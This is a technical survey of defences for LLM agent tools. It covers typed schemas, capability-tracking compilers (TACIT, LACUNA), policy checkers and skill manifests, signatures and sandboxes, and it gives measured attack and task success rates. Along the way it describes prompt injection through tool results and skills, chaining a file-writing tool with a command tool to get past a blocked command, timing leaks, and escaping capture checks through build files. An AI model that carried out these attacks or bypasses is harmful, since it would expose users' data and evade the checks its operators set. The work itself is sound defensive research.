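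Without such limits, an agent can get a wrong result and no error. In one of their tests, a search for people at companies of a certain size found 28,417 with the job title `vp` but none with `vice_president`, because the service didn't recognize the longer form and returned an empty list. An agent could then tell its user that these companies have no vice presidents. When the researchers gave 12 models parameters like this with only examples of the permitted values, the models chose a wrong value in all 88 attempts. With the full list in the schema, they made no such mistake in 89 attempts. These mistakes didn't involve an attacker, but the full list also leaves an attacker fewer values to choose from.

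In *Tool Schema Design Is Your Blast Radius* (Pan, 2026), the programmer Tian Pan recommends designing every parameter as a security control. A developer can often replace a free string with a short list. Suppose an agent has to save a report:

```ts
const Loose = Type.Object({ path: Type.String() });

const Narrow = Type.Object({
  report: Type.Union([Type.Literal("daily"), Type.Literal("weekly")]),
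});
```

The first schema lets the model supply any path, while the second only lets it choose between two reports, and the developer's code decides where each one goes. Pan applies the same idea to whole tools, for example by replacing a general mail tool with one that can write only to the current user. These restrictions make the agent less flexible, and some tasks need a free string. If a tool writes a file wherever the user wants, its schema can't list every path, so the tool's code has to check that the path is inside a permitted folder. The code should also write the file directly instead of going through a shell.

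A build can include stronger checks than a type checker. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a program that analyzes an agent's source code and treats the model's output as untrusted once it enters a tool. The program can then look for places where that output reaches a dangerous operation, such as the shell command in bytebot. A developer could run it before each release. It still relies on rules to recognize dangerous operations, and the type checker wouldn't catch any that the rules omit.

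Narrow types can fail if a library doesn't enforce them. *MCPGuard* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the Model Context Protocol specification with its official software kits and confirmed 13 gaps in the Python kit and 19 in the TypeScript kit. For example, the specification limits one number to between 0 and 1, but the Python kit accepted 1,001. Both kits passed the protocol's official tests. These gaps concern the protocol's own messages, and many are probably harmless, but they show why a developer should test a limit with a value that breaks it.

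### Safe tools that are unsafe together

Even narrow, careful checks on each tool can miss a danger that comes from combining two tools. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones, such as those that delete files. An agent can use the first tool to write a blocked command into a script, then use the second to run the script. The second tool allows this because it checks only the text of the command it receives, which contains nothing forbidden.

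A compiler would not connect the two tools, because neither function calls the other. The model chooses that order at runtime. Zha and colleagues searched 10,121 MCP servers for such combinations, using a scanner that relies partly on a language model. It produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, 31% of them involving more than one tool. They tested 150 of the reports in a sandbox and confirmed 124, including 19 of the 20 that involved several tools. In those 19 cases, the last tool did no harm when they ran it alone. The other reports are unconfirmed, so the share of real flaws that involve more than one tool may differ from 31%.

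### Text that comes back from a tool

A compiler can check that a tool returns text, but not whether the text contains instructions the model might follow. Suppose the shop's support agent has a tool that reads customer messages, and a customer writes a message asking the agent to look up other people's addresses and include them in its reply. The tool correctly returns the message as a string, and the host adds it to the conversation. If the model then follows the customer's instruction, every later tool call may also have the right types.

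*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that such an injection can steer a model without breaking any access control, since the agent uses only permissions it already has. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) discusses a case involving the database service Supabase, where text from users reached an agent that held a `service_role` key. This key gives nearly unlimited access to a project's data, far more than the agent needed to answer users.

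Building tools into the host doesn't prevent prompt injection. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) put injections into the results of tools that an agent called directly as functions, and 28.4% of the attacks succeeded. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are old models. Current ones may do better, but the functions' types wouldn't be the cause of any improvement.

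Types can help where a tool doesn't need to return free text. If a user asks how many invoices are overdue, a tool can return the number 12, which leaves no room for an instruction. But Shi and colleagues found that only 234 of 1,856 MCP tools had an output schema, which declares what a tool returns. An agent that summarizes mail also has to read the text of the mail, even if the mail tool has an output schema.

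In those cases, it is better to limit what the agent can do after it reads untrusted text. *Systematization of Knowledge* recommends giving an agent the fewest permissions its task requires. Pan goes further and suggests removing destructive tools for any turn that follows untrusted content. The host can do this without loading anything new, since it only removes tools from the list.

Such limits have a cost. Maloyan and Namiot measured it for agents connected to several MCP servers by restricting how data could pass from one server to another:

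| Rule for data passing between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user has to approve it | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Never allowed | 8.7% | 61.8% |

The strictest rule stopped most attacks, but the agent failed at about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Asking the user looks like a good compromise in these figures, although people who see many approval prompts may stop reading them. An instruction in the system prompt not to pass data between servers without confirmation helped much less, lowering the attack success rate only to 47.2%.

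### What a fixed tool list still gains

Despite these weaknesses, fixing the tool list at build time has three advantages, none of which depends on a compiler detecting hostile code.

With a fixed list of tools, only the developers and the maintainers of the packages they use can add code to the agent. If the host loads skills and plugins, the author of everything the user installs can too. The fixed list has less of an advantage if the developers replace each skill with a tool that needs many new packages. A typed tool might add dozens of package maintainers, while a skill that contains only instructions adds one author, so developers should count the people each would add before assuming that the typed version is safer.

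A fixed list also makes changes easier to review. When developers update a program, they can compare the new source code and lockfile with the old ones. In the `arrayref` attack, the lockfile would have shown a new version of a very small library and an unfamiliar package, `proc-macro1`, though a reviewer could easily have mistaken it for the genuine package. The review has to happen before the build, because the build would run the malicious script. For LiteLLM, reviewers would have had to compare the published packages, because the code on GitHub hadn't changed.

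Finally, no new tool can appear in the middle of a session. This matters because each added tool creates new combinations. An agent with 10 tools has 90 ordered pairs of different tools, and an 11th adds 20 more. Developers who know the full list can test the important pairs before a release, but they can't test combinations with a tool that a server adds during a session. Maloyan and Namiot found that with one hostile server, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time when it was the only server and 78.3% when it was one of five. They connected the servers before the test, so the experiment measured the effect of having more servers, not of adding one during a session.

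A fixed list doesn't have to give the model every tool at all times. Rombaut found that AutoCodeRover, a coding agent with a fixed list, offers different tools in different phases of its work. If the mail-sending tool is absent while an agent reads customers' messages, a prompt injection can't make the agent call it then. This protection doesn't depend on the model refusing, because, as Pan points out, a tool's absence is a property of the registry. But a prompt injection could still make the agent send mail if it has another way to do so, such as a command line.

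### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have implemented the same agent abilities both as skills and as typed tools fixed at build time, and compared the security of the two. The closest studies compare tools that an agent calls directly as functions with the same tools on MCP servers, and they reach opposite overall results.

| Study | Attack scenarios | Success against direct function calls | Success against MCP |
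|---|---|---|---|
| Maloyan and Namiot | 847 | 26.4% | 52.8% |
| Gasmi and colleagues | 3,250 | 73.5% | 62.6% |

The two studies' totals probably differ in large part because they tested different attacks. Maloyan and Namiot mostly tested text that misleads the model, along with attacks that exploit features of MCP. Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging AI and Software Security*, also tested ordinary software attacks, such as tampering with a call's arguments or adding an unauthorized tool. These software attacks worked better against direct function calls, where the tools and the agent share one program, than against MCP, where separate servers made them harder. For attacks aimed at the model, Gasmi and colleagues also found MCP more exposed, as Maloyan and Namiot had.

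The results of both studies concern where a tool runs and how it communicates with the agent, which is only part of the difference between runtime loading and typed registration. The tools had schemas in both forms, and neither study compared checked code with unchecked code, so the results don't show how much a compiler helps. Neither study included skills.

Other comparisons rely on analysis instead of experiments. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) compares declared MCP tools with an unrestricted command line on 14 points. It favors the command line on setup, speed and cost, but favors MCP on security because a server exposes only the operations it declares. Li and colleagues judge the security trade-offs of skills "qualitatively more severe" than those of ChatGPT plugins or MCP, partly because a skill combines instructions and scripts in one folder. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither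 shows how often an attack would succeed.

Rates of malicious or vulnerable software can't fill this gap. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) cites earlier research that found that 7.2% of MCP servers were vulnerable and 5.5% had malicious instructions in their tool descriptions. These figures can't be compared with the rates for malicious skills, which vary widely depending on how researchers defined "malicious" and when they collected their data.

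Comparisons with npm, PyPI or crates.io are also limited because the share of malicious packages doesn't reflect how widely each package is used. The three Rust packages in the `arrayref` attack were popular, but they would hardly change that share on crates.io. Most programs that use these packages also have nothing to do with agents. The two groups overlap too, since a skill's script and a typed tool can depend on the same compromised package.

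A direct test would build each of several abilities, such as issuing refunds and reading customers' messages, as both a skill and a typed tool, with the same model, permissions and tasks. Researchers could then try a hostile author, a compromised package and an injection in a customer's message separately, since typed registration may help a great deal against one and not at all against another. They would also need a third version that loads the same typed code at runtime. Without it, they couldn't tell whether any improvement came from the types or from fixing the list of tools at build time.

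## Type systems that limit what agent code may do

An ordinary function type, such as that of `sendEmail`, gives the arguments and result but not the powers the code uses. Some type systems add part of this information by also listing in the type which powers the code may use. The compiler then rejects code that needs powers the surrounding program doesn't allow.

TACIT and LACUNA apply this idea to agents. Both come from a group at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, that includes Martin Odersky, the creator of the programming language Scala.

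### How a type lists powers

Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, built TACIT on capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3. The compiler works out which capabilities each value can reach and records them in the value's type. This list is called a capture set. Here are two functions, with their types in the comments:

```scala
val measure = (text: String) => text.length         // String -> Int
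val save    = (text: String) => report.write(text)  // String ->{report} Unit
```

`report` is a capability for writing to one file. `measure` uses no capabilities, so its capture set is empty and it is a pure function, which can only compute a result from its input. `save` affects the outside world, and its type includes the capability it needs to do so. `Unit` means that the function returns no useful value. A double arrow in a type, as in `String => Unit`, allows a function to use any capabilities.

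The compiler accepts a function only if the surrounding code allows every capability in the function's capture set. It rejects `save` wherever the program requires a pure function, because `save` captures `report` and a pure function may not capture any capabilities. The compiler also tracks capabilities wrapped in other objects. If a logger writes to `report`, the logger's type lists `report`, and the compiler treats any function that uses the logger as having access to that file.

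Capture checking could have exposed `faster_log`, the Rust package that searched log files for private keys and sent them to a server. Its log-packing function would have needed a network capability, which a developer has no reason to give it. This assumes the compiler checked the package under the same rules as the rest of the program. A malicious mail tool would be harder to expose, since every mail tool needs the network and a capture set doesn't list recipients.

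A capture set is an upper limit on what the code might do. If a function writes to a file only when an error occurs, its type still lists the file, so the compiler may reject code that would have been harmless on a particular run.

*What's in the Box* (2025) reports that the extra check accounted for less than 15% of the time needed to compile Scala's standard library. Machine-checked proofs show that the underlying type system is sound, and *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) adds one for an extension that can exclude whole kinds of capability. These proofs concern a mathematical model of the language, so the compiler could still contain a bug.

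### Reading a private ledger with TACIT

TACIT is an MCP server that runs Scala code. Existing agents such as Claude Code can connect to it without modification. The model then writes a short program instead of requesting tools one at a time, and TACIT compiles the whole program before running any of it. The program can reach files, commands and the network only through TACIT's library.

TACIT is designed to keep private files even from the agent's own model. The model may run on another company's servers, and once a secret is in its context, an injection could get the agent to send it elsewhere. The user marks certain folders as classified, and when the agent's code reads a file in one of them, it receives the text in a sealed container:

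```scala
class Classified[T]:
  def map[U](f: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

The agent's code can't open the container. It can only pass a function to `map`, which applies the function to the content and seals the result in a new container. The single arrow in `T -> U` means the function must be pure.

Suppose a user asks whether a private ledger contains any unpaid invoices. The compiler accepts this program:

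```scala
requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  val ledger = readClassified("/shop/private/ledger.txt")
  val hasUnpaid = ledger.map(text => text.contains("unpaid"))
  println(hasUnpaid)
}
```

TACIT sends the printed result to two places. The user's terminal shows the real answer, `true` or `false`, while the model receives only `Classified(****)`.

Now suppose a prompt injection leads the model to copy the ledger into an ordinary file, which it could read later:

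```scala
requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  val ledger = readClassified("/shop/private/ledger.txt")
  val notes = access("/shop/notes.txt")
  ledger.map(text => notes.write(text))
}
```

The compiler rejects this program because `map` accepts only a pure function, and the function passed to it captures `notes`, giving it the type `String ->{notes} Unit`. Odersky and colleagues show the same mistake in code from one of their agent runs, where the compiler reported that the file's capability "cannot flow into capture set {}". Printing the text or sending it over the network inside `map` fails for the same reason.

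An ordinary sandbox would probably have allowed the copy, since the agent has permission to read the ledger and to write notes. The harm comes from moving data from the ledger into the notes, which a sandbox that controls access to each file doesn't track.

File access also has a limited lifetime, because `requestFileSystem` creates a capability that works only inside its block. If the agent's code tries to return a function that uses the capability to open a file later, the compiler rejects it, because the function's type would have to name a capability that doesn't exist outside the block. The library enforces the folder limit at runtime, so code that asks for a path outside `/shop` still compiles but is stopped when it runs. The agent's code also supplies the name `/shop`, so a firm limit on which folders it may request has to come from the library or a sandbox.

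An agent often needs to do more with private text than search it for a word. TACIT can pass classified text to a second model that the user trusts, such as one on the user's own computer, and keep the answer classified. The main model can then have a secret contract summarized without receiving the contract or the summary.

All of this would fail if the model's code could discard the capture sets. TACIT therefore compiles that code in Scala's safe mode, which forbids features such as unchecked type conversions and reflection.

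### How TACIT performed

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They combined each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, some of which contained ready-made Scala code for reading the secrets. Another 11 tasks were direct requests for secrets or impersonations of someone in authority, such as a system administrator. The researchers ran these 131 trials twice for each model, once with the secrets in the sealed container and once with them as plain text.

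| Trials without a leak | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed, all 131 trials | 100% | 100% |
| Plain text, all 131 trials | 98.5% | 91.6% |
| Plain text, 120 trials with injections | 100% | 97.5% |
| Plain text, 11 malicious requests | 81.8% | 27.3% |

The worst result for plain text was MiniMax's, which revealed secrets in response to eight of the 11 malicious requests. This has little effect on the totals because those requests make up only a twelfth of the trials.

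The perfect score with sealed secrets is expected from the design, since a model can't repeat text it never receives. It mainly shows that these attacks exposed no flaw in the implementation. Even if the trials were independent, 131 trials without a leak would be consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 2%.

The agents could still do useful work with the protection in place. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with sealed secrets and 83.3% with plain text, while MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Sonnet's improvement may come from the setup, because with plain text it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

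The researchers also adapted AgentDojo, a widely used prompt-injection benchmark with banking, office, chat and travel tasks. They ran 963 attacks against each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high, and the benchmark counted one as successful. In that case, the agent booked the hotel the user wanted but quoted a review that recommended the attacker's hotel.

Pure functions may have contributed less to this result than to the result of the test with the project. The prompt for the AgentDojo version includes a warning that side effects inside `map` run immediately, which suggests that functions such as `sendMoney` didn't carry tracked capabilities there. The protection may have come mostly from keeping the injected text out of the main model's context.

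Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's task completion rate on AgentDojo as comparable to that of CaMeL, an earlier defense that tracks where data came from while a program runs. That is generous, because TACIT did worse in six of the eight comparisons. With o4-mini-high, it completed 52.9% of the office tasks, against 81.4% for CaMeL. The largest difference favored TACIT, which completed 64.3% of the travel tasks with Gemini, against 1.4% for CaMeL.

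The researchers compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on two other benchmarks to test whether writing typed programs makes agents less capable. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, all three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems.

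The compiler's rejections caused little delay. On tau2-bench, between 0.32% and 7.93% of programs needed a retry, depending on the model and the type of task, and one or two retries were usually enough. The small gains on that benchmark may not come from types, because the TACIT agents wrote programs that could combine several tools, while the other agents called tools one at a time. No third group wrote programs without type checks.

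Models released since these tests may write better Scala and resist more attacks, so the retry rates and the results with plain text could be out of date. The result with sealed secrets should change less, because it doesn't rely on the model to refuse.

### LACUNA checks code at the moment of use

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer leave a gap in a program for a model to fill. The developer writes the gap as `agent[T](task)`, where `task` is a request in ordinary language and `T` is the type of result the program needs. When the running program reaches the gap, the model writes code for it, and LACUNA compiles that code as if the developer had written it there, with access to the same variables and functions. If the code fails to compile, the model receives the error messages and tries again.

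The researchers illustrate this with an account balance:

```scala
var balance: Int = 100
agent[Int]("subtract 50 and return the new balance")

// The model writes:
//   balance -= 50
//   s"remaining: $balance"
```

The model's second line produces text, but the program needs a whole number. The compiler rejects both lines, so the balance stays at 100. An agent that ran the code without checking it would subtract 50 before the wrong result caused an error, and a retry could then subtract another 50.

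This all-or-nothing guarantee applies only to code that the compiler rejects. Code that compiles can still stop halfway, for example if it changes the balance and then loses its network connection.

Zhao and colleagues tested LACUNA on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 difficult research questions with a fixed collection of documents. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated code, and the agent answered 27.1% of the questions correctly, averaging 0.7 retries per question. The researchers conclude that checking doesn't reduce accuracy, but the experiment can't show that because they didn't run the agent without the check.

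LACUNA did noticeably worse than ordinary tool calls on tau2-bench:

| Model | Tasks solved with LACUNA, of 392 | Tasks solved with tool calls, of 392 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 29.1% | 33.2% |

The paper describes DeepSeek's 76.0% as "on par" with tool calling, though the difference is about 55 tasks. The gap was widest in the retail tasks, where DeepSeek solved 58.8% with LACUNA and 80.9% with tool calls. The compiler rejected 22.4% of DeepSeek's code for those tasks and 89% of Gemini's code for the telecom tasks. TACIT's agents had no such drop in performance on the same benchmark, so types alone probably don't explain LACUNA's result, but the two tests used different models and settings.

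On AgentDojo, eight of 1,898 attacks against LACUNA succeeded. The compiler limits the model's code to the capabilities the developer made available at the gap, but a prompt injection can still get the model to misuse one of them. If a task requires sending mail, for example, the compiler will also accept code that sends a message to the attacker.

One response is to reduce an agent's privileges after it reads untrusted data. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) does this in Haskell by lowering the model's privileges to those of the data's source and restricting its later tool calls accordingly. This resembles Pan's advice to remove destructive tools after an agent reads untrusted content, but the restriction comes from labels on the data instead of a developer's list of tools.

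*L3M* (2026) has a separate model read an untrusted page, with no access to the main agent's files or the network. In its example, an agent needs to know whether a bug report describes a particular kind of fault. The separate model can return only one of three words, so a malicious page can influence which word the agent receives but can't pass it an instruction. The choice carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. The protection fails if the main agent also opens the page.

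### Typed does not have to mean fixed

In the refund example, the compiler had finished before the model wrote any arguments, so it couldn't check them. TACIT and LACUNA run the compiler during the session and can therefore check the model's own code, including the arguments in it. Whether a compiler checks an agent's code and whether developers fix that code before release are therefore separate choices:

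| | Fixed before release | Can change during a session |
|---|---|---|
| **Compiler checks types** | A typed refund tool in a closed registry | Code that a model writes for TACIT or LACUNA |
| **No type check** | A fixed list of tools in plain Python | A skill with a Python script |

In LACUNA, a skill can be a typed function such as `reviewPR(diff: Diff): Review`, which takes a proposed code change and returns a review. The developer can write the whole function, leave all of it to the model, or write the main steps and leave gaps for the model to fill. During a session, an agent can define a new version with the same name, and once that version compiles, later calls will use it.

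An agent can gain abilities at runtime and still have its code type-checked, but it loses the review and advance testing that a fixed tool list allows. A closed registry of untyped Python tools allows that review and testing, but it lacks type checking and can't add tools at runtime.

Checking later doesn't help the compiler judge intent either: in both TACIT and LACUNA, code that refunds the wrong amount can still compile.

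### Checking rules and configurations

A program can also check the rules that govern an agent's tools, even if the tools have no capability types. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) turns a company's written policy into rules that block certain tool calls. A language model drafts the rules, each of which names some tools and a condition. For example, a rule might block a booking change until the user has confirmed it. An ordinary program then checks the drafts against the tools' schemas and repairs or rejects any that couldn't work.

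This check found faults in 29 of 79 draft rules for an airline and 7 of 53 for a shop. One of the shop's rules would have left the agent stuck at the start of every conversation, because it blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer.

Yu and colleagues tested the finished rules on tau2-bench and measured violations with a separate set of rules they wrote by hand. With NOMOS, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. Part of this improvement depends on how strictly one reads the policy. If a single confirmation from the user can cover several changes, the share fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% for the shop.

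NOMOS repeats most of its checks whenever it loads a rule file, so it can examine rules added after the original build. In one case, it removed a rule that would have blocked all 14 airline tools. But it examines each rule separately when looking for deadlocks, so two rules that pass can still block each other. Only the original compilation checks whether a rule reads an argument that the tool has.

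That last check made a large difference on AgentDojo. Some draft rules checked for an argument called `recipient` in tools that had none; the mail tool's argument, for example, was `recipients`. These rules never blocked anything, and in the chat tasks 15 of 105 attacks got through. After NOMOS repaired the chat rule, no attacks got through, but the agent's success rate on harmless chat tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

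The repaired rule matches every schema but is still too strict for many legitimate chat tasks. It refuses any recipient, channel or web address that the user didn't name, and these tasks require the agent to find one in a message. Across AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, NOMOS lowered success on harmless tasks by 5 to 76 percentage points compared with no defense.

*ETAS* (2026) builds such rules into a programming language for agents. The compiler checks which operations an agent may request and in what order, so a developer could require approval before a refund. The host must repeat some checks at runtime, because approval may depend on what a person does while the program is running.

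Liu (2026) presents λ_A, a small formal language for describing agents that configuration files assemble from a model, a prompt and some tools. Liu proves that a well-typed agent either returns a result of the expected type or stops with a defined error. A loop limited to *n* rounds also ends within *n* rounds, as long as each model call and tool call ends. If each round makes one model call at a cent per call, a limit of 20 rounds keeps the cost of those calls to 20 cents.

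A checker based on λ_A found that 94.1% of 835 configurations from GitHub were incomplete, though not necessarily broken. Liu examined 50 of the reported errors by hand, and in 23 of them Python code or an environment variable supplied the missing part. When the checker also analyzed the Python code, its precision on those 50 rose from 54% to 96%. An agent's behavior is often spread over several files, so checking its configuration alone can be misleading.

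λ_A says little about an agent's powers. It treats models and tools as functions from text to text, so a tool that reads a file has the same type as one that deletes it.

*ACaM* (2026) analyzes each tool's source code to determine what the tool can do, so a tool's author can't hide a capability by leaving it out of the description. It works on ordinary agent code without declared capabilities, and uses a language model only where the code's structure isn't enough to tell what a tool can do. ACaM can't analyze remote services or deliberately obscured code, but it reports them as unanalyzable instead of passing them.

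### Where the protection ends

The widest gap in TACIT is that its library lets an agent run named programs, which work outside Scala's type system. An example in the library's documentation permits `pip` and `python`, either of which can run code that the compiler never checks. Odersky and colleagues advise allowing only specific safe commands and give `git diff` and `sbt` as examples. But `sbt`, Scala's build tool, runs code from a project's build files. An agent that can also edit those files can get around the capture sets, much as Zha and colleagues' agents combined a tool that wrote files with one that ran them. The researchers recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical.

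Pure functions can also leak information through timing. Code inside `map` could run for a second if the ledger contains the word "unpaid" and finish at once if it doesn't. The model would still receive only `Classified(****)`, but the delay would reveal the answer. Each run leaks about one bit, so copying a long document this way would be very slow, but copying a short password would be feasible.

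The guarantees also depend on code that the compiler can't fully check. TACIT's reusable library has about 1,000 lines, and its developers can mark a module as safe even if it uses features that safe mode forbids, such as when it caches results in a way that other code can't observe. If they are wrong, the compiler will accept programs that use the module to leak data. Users can make a similar mistake by forgetting to mark a folder as classified. Still, 1,000 lines that every agent shares are much easier to review than a new script for each skill.

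Somebody also has to write typed wrappers for the tools. For tau2-bench, these took a few hundred lines for each type of business, about as many as the schemas they replaced. The shared library requires knowledge of capture checking, which few programmers have. Existing Python skills get no protection until somebody rewrites their scripts or puts their actions behind typed functions.

No wrapper gives a type to the instructions in a skill. In the `overdue-invoices` skill, withholding the mail capability would enforce "Do not send them", but the instruction to draft one reminder for each customer is harder to enforce. A type can require a list of reminders, and a more elaborate one could require the right number, but neither can ensure that each letter is accurate and polite. LACUNA has the same limit, because the request in `agent[Note]("review this file against the checklist")` is ordinary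 text. The compiler can ensure that the model's code returns a `Note`, but not that the model checked the file against the whole checklist.

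## Manifests, signatures and sandboxes for skills loaded at runtime

Rewriting existing skills in a typed language would take a lot of work, so other designs keep SKILL.md as it is and add checks around it. A host can require a skill to list the permissions it needs, accept only skills that a trusted person has signed, or run a skill's scripts in a sandbox. These checks can stop a skill from using a permission it was never given, but they are much less effective against a skill that misuses a permission the user's task requires.

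### Permissions listed in a manifest

In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` field removes approval prompts but doesn't stop a skill from using other tools. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGuard*, propose a manifest that does set a limit. For the `overdue-invoices` skill, it might look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "permissions": [
    {
      "capability": "file.read",
      "effect": "allow",
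      "constraints": { "workspace_only": true }
    },
    { "capability": "shell.execute", "effect": "confirm" }
  ]
}
```

With `confirm`, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the rest of the session, or refuse. SkillGuard enforces the manifest in five steps:

1. When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the manifest's permissions to a policy for the session.
2. Before each tool call, a hook in the host passes the call to SkillGuard.
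3. SkillGuard translates the tool's name into a permission, since hosts use different names for similar tools.
4. It searches the policy for that permission and compares any constraints with the call's arguments.
5. If it finds a match, it allows the call or asks the user. In the experiments, it blocked calls without a match.

Shell commands need a closer check because a command like `python3 scripts/overdue.py` could do almost anything. SkillGuard has a second agent read the command and any script it names, then list the permissions they would use. If the script uploads files and the manifest doesn't mention uploading, SkillGuard blocks the command. The second agent can misread a script, so the check is weaker than a proof.

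Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 cases from *Skill-Inject*, the benchmark that adds harmful instructions to normal skills. Each case had two versions, one in which the harmful instruction blended in and one in which it was obvious.

| Host and model | Blended-in attacks that succeeded, without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard | Obvious attacks that succeeded, without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
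|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 28 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| **All three** | **35.3%** | **20.7%** | **36.7%** | **18.0%** |

SkillGuard lowered the agents' success on the users' own tasks from 87.1% to 80.6%. The whole drop came from Codex CLI, which went from completing 40 of 41 tasks to 32. These tests included the blended-in attacks, so the figures don't show how SkillGuard affects a user whose skills are all clean. SkillGuard also increased token use by 24.7% on average. Codex CLI took nearly twice as long, while Claude Code finished sooner because it tended to stop after a blocked call.

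The test used unusually good manifests, which two of the researchers wrote by hand from the safe versions of the skills. A hostile author would write their own manifest and could declare the permission to upload files. The results therefore apply to skills that somebody altered after a trustworthy person had described them. A verified pin on the safe version would have stopped every attack in the test, because the files had changed. A manifest could add more protection when an injection arrives from a web page without changing the files, but the test included no such attacks.

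Pan and colleagues don't report how many prompts a user would see, because they approved every declared permission automatically. There could be many, since the design asks the user about dangerous permissions, and about three quarters of the permissions in their survey of marketplace skills were rated "dangerous" or higher. They call their results a lower bound on SkillGuard's effectiveness, since a real user might refuse some requests. But the design also includes asking the user about undeclared actions, and a user who approved one would let through an attack that the test blocked.

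Some attacks succeeded without new permissions. An altered email skill forwarded the whole inbox to a stranger, using the permissions it already had for sending mail. Another skill replaced politically sensitive words in a document, which takes the same file access as any other edit. The researchers recommend limiting the web addresses a skill may contact. That wouldn't stop the forwarding if it went through the user's normal mail service. In that case, the manifest would have to limit the recipients.

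Permissions also accumulate across skills, because SkillGuard checks each call against the policy for the whole session. If the user loads a mail skill beside `overdue-invoices`, the agent gains permission to send the reminders. The host can't easily separate the two skills, because the model reads both sets of instructions in one conversation and a tool call doesn't show which skill prompted it.

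### Signed skills in a frozen set

A manifest deserves no more trust than the person who wrote it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* adds a signature from someone the operator has chosen to trust. The host loads each skill in seven steps:

1. It reads the manifest and rejects it if a field is missing or unknown.
2. It looks up the signer in a list of trusted keys.
3. It verifies the signature over the manifest and the skill's content.
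4. It confirms that the signer may approve skills of this sensitivity.
5. It confirms that the user may run them.
6. It confirms that the signer may vouch for the level of checking the manifest claims.
7. It registers the declared capabilities with the part of the host that checks tool calls.

If any step fails, the skill doesn't load. The host finishes all seven steps before it reads any outside input, so a prompt injection can't influence which keys it trusts. It then keeps the same set of skills until it restarts, so the operator can test the full set in advance, as with a closed tool registry. This loses some of the speed of runtime loading, because a user who corrects the wording of the invoice skill needs a new signature and a restart before the agent follows the new wording.

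A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved these exact files, but not that the files are harmless, that the signer read them carefully, or that the skill does only what its manifest declares. Someone who steals the key can sign malware, and the paper excludes stolen keys from the attacks it considers. The signature also has to cover every file in the folder. TrojanPony's updater had a valid signature, but the malicious library beside it did not have to be signed.

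The design doesn't let a signature alone reduce the number of approvals. Each manifest also records how thoroughly the skill has been checked, and the host uses that level when the agent requests an action it can't undo by itself, such as sending mail or making a payment.

| Level | What somebody has done | When the host asks for approval of an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | No check of the skill's behavior | Every time |
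| Declared | A trusted signer examined the skill and vouched for its list of capabilities | When the action is outside the list |
| Tested | The skill also passed a test with agents told to favor destructive actions | When the action is outside the list |
| Formal | A program checked a proof that the skill stays within the list | When the action is outside the list |

A person or a fixed policy may give the approval. If a signer vouched for `overdue-invoices` without a mail capability, an attempt to send the reminders would need approval. If the list of capabilities included mail, the host would send them automatically, despite the instruction not to.

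After a run, the host can compare the changes to a set of files with its log of approved and completed actions, checking that every change has a log entry and vice versa. In simulations, this comparison raised no false alarms in 5,400 clean runs and caught all 21,600 planted faults. The perfect score is unsurprising because the planted faults were exactly the kinds of mismatch the comparison checks for, such as a file that changed without approval.

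A more varied test used 4,816 hostile requests written by models from ten families. The open-source version of the host, which also scans for sensitive data, caught 76.3% of them and raised no false alarms on 4,908 legitimate requests. According to the paper, the misses were failed attempts, such as refusals and malformed output, that contained no real fault.

The log comparison covers only the operation and its target, so it can't detect false information written to the right file. It also misses an agent that reads a secret and passes it on through a channel the log doesn't cover. Neither a pin nor a signature covers the web pages that a skill links to.

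### A formal containment condition

A signer who vouches for a list of capabilities is giving an opinion, which Bhardwaj (2026) tries to replace with a proof in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*. The framework covers eight kinds of resource: files, the network, environment variables, the shell, other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. A skill has one of four levels of access to each: none < read < write < admin.

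For a resource *r*, let *declared*(*r*) be the level in the manifest and *inferred*(*r*) the level that an analysis of the skill's files finds. The skill passes if this holds for all eight resources:

*inferred*(*r*) ≤ *declared*(*r*)

Here is how three of the resources might look for the invoice skill:

| Resource | Declared | Inferred from the honest script | Inferred if the script also uploads the ledger |
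|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Read | Read | Read |
| Shell | Write | Write | Write |
| Network | None | None | Write |

The honest version passes. The other fails because its network access is higher than the manifest allows.

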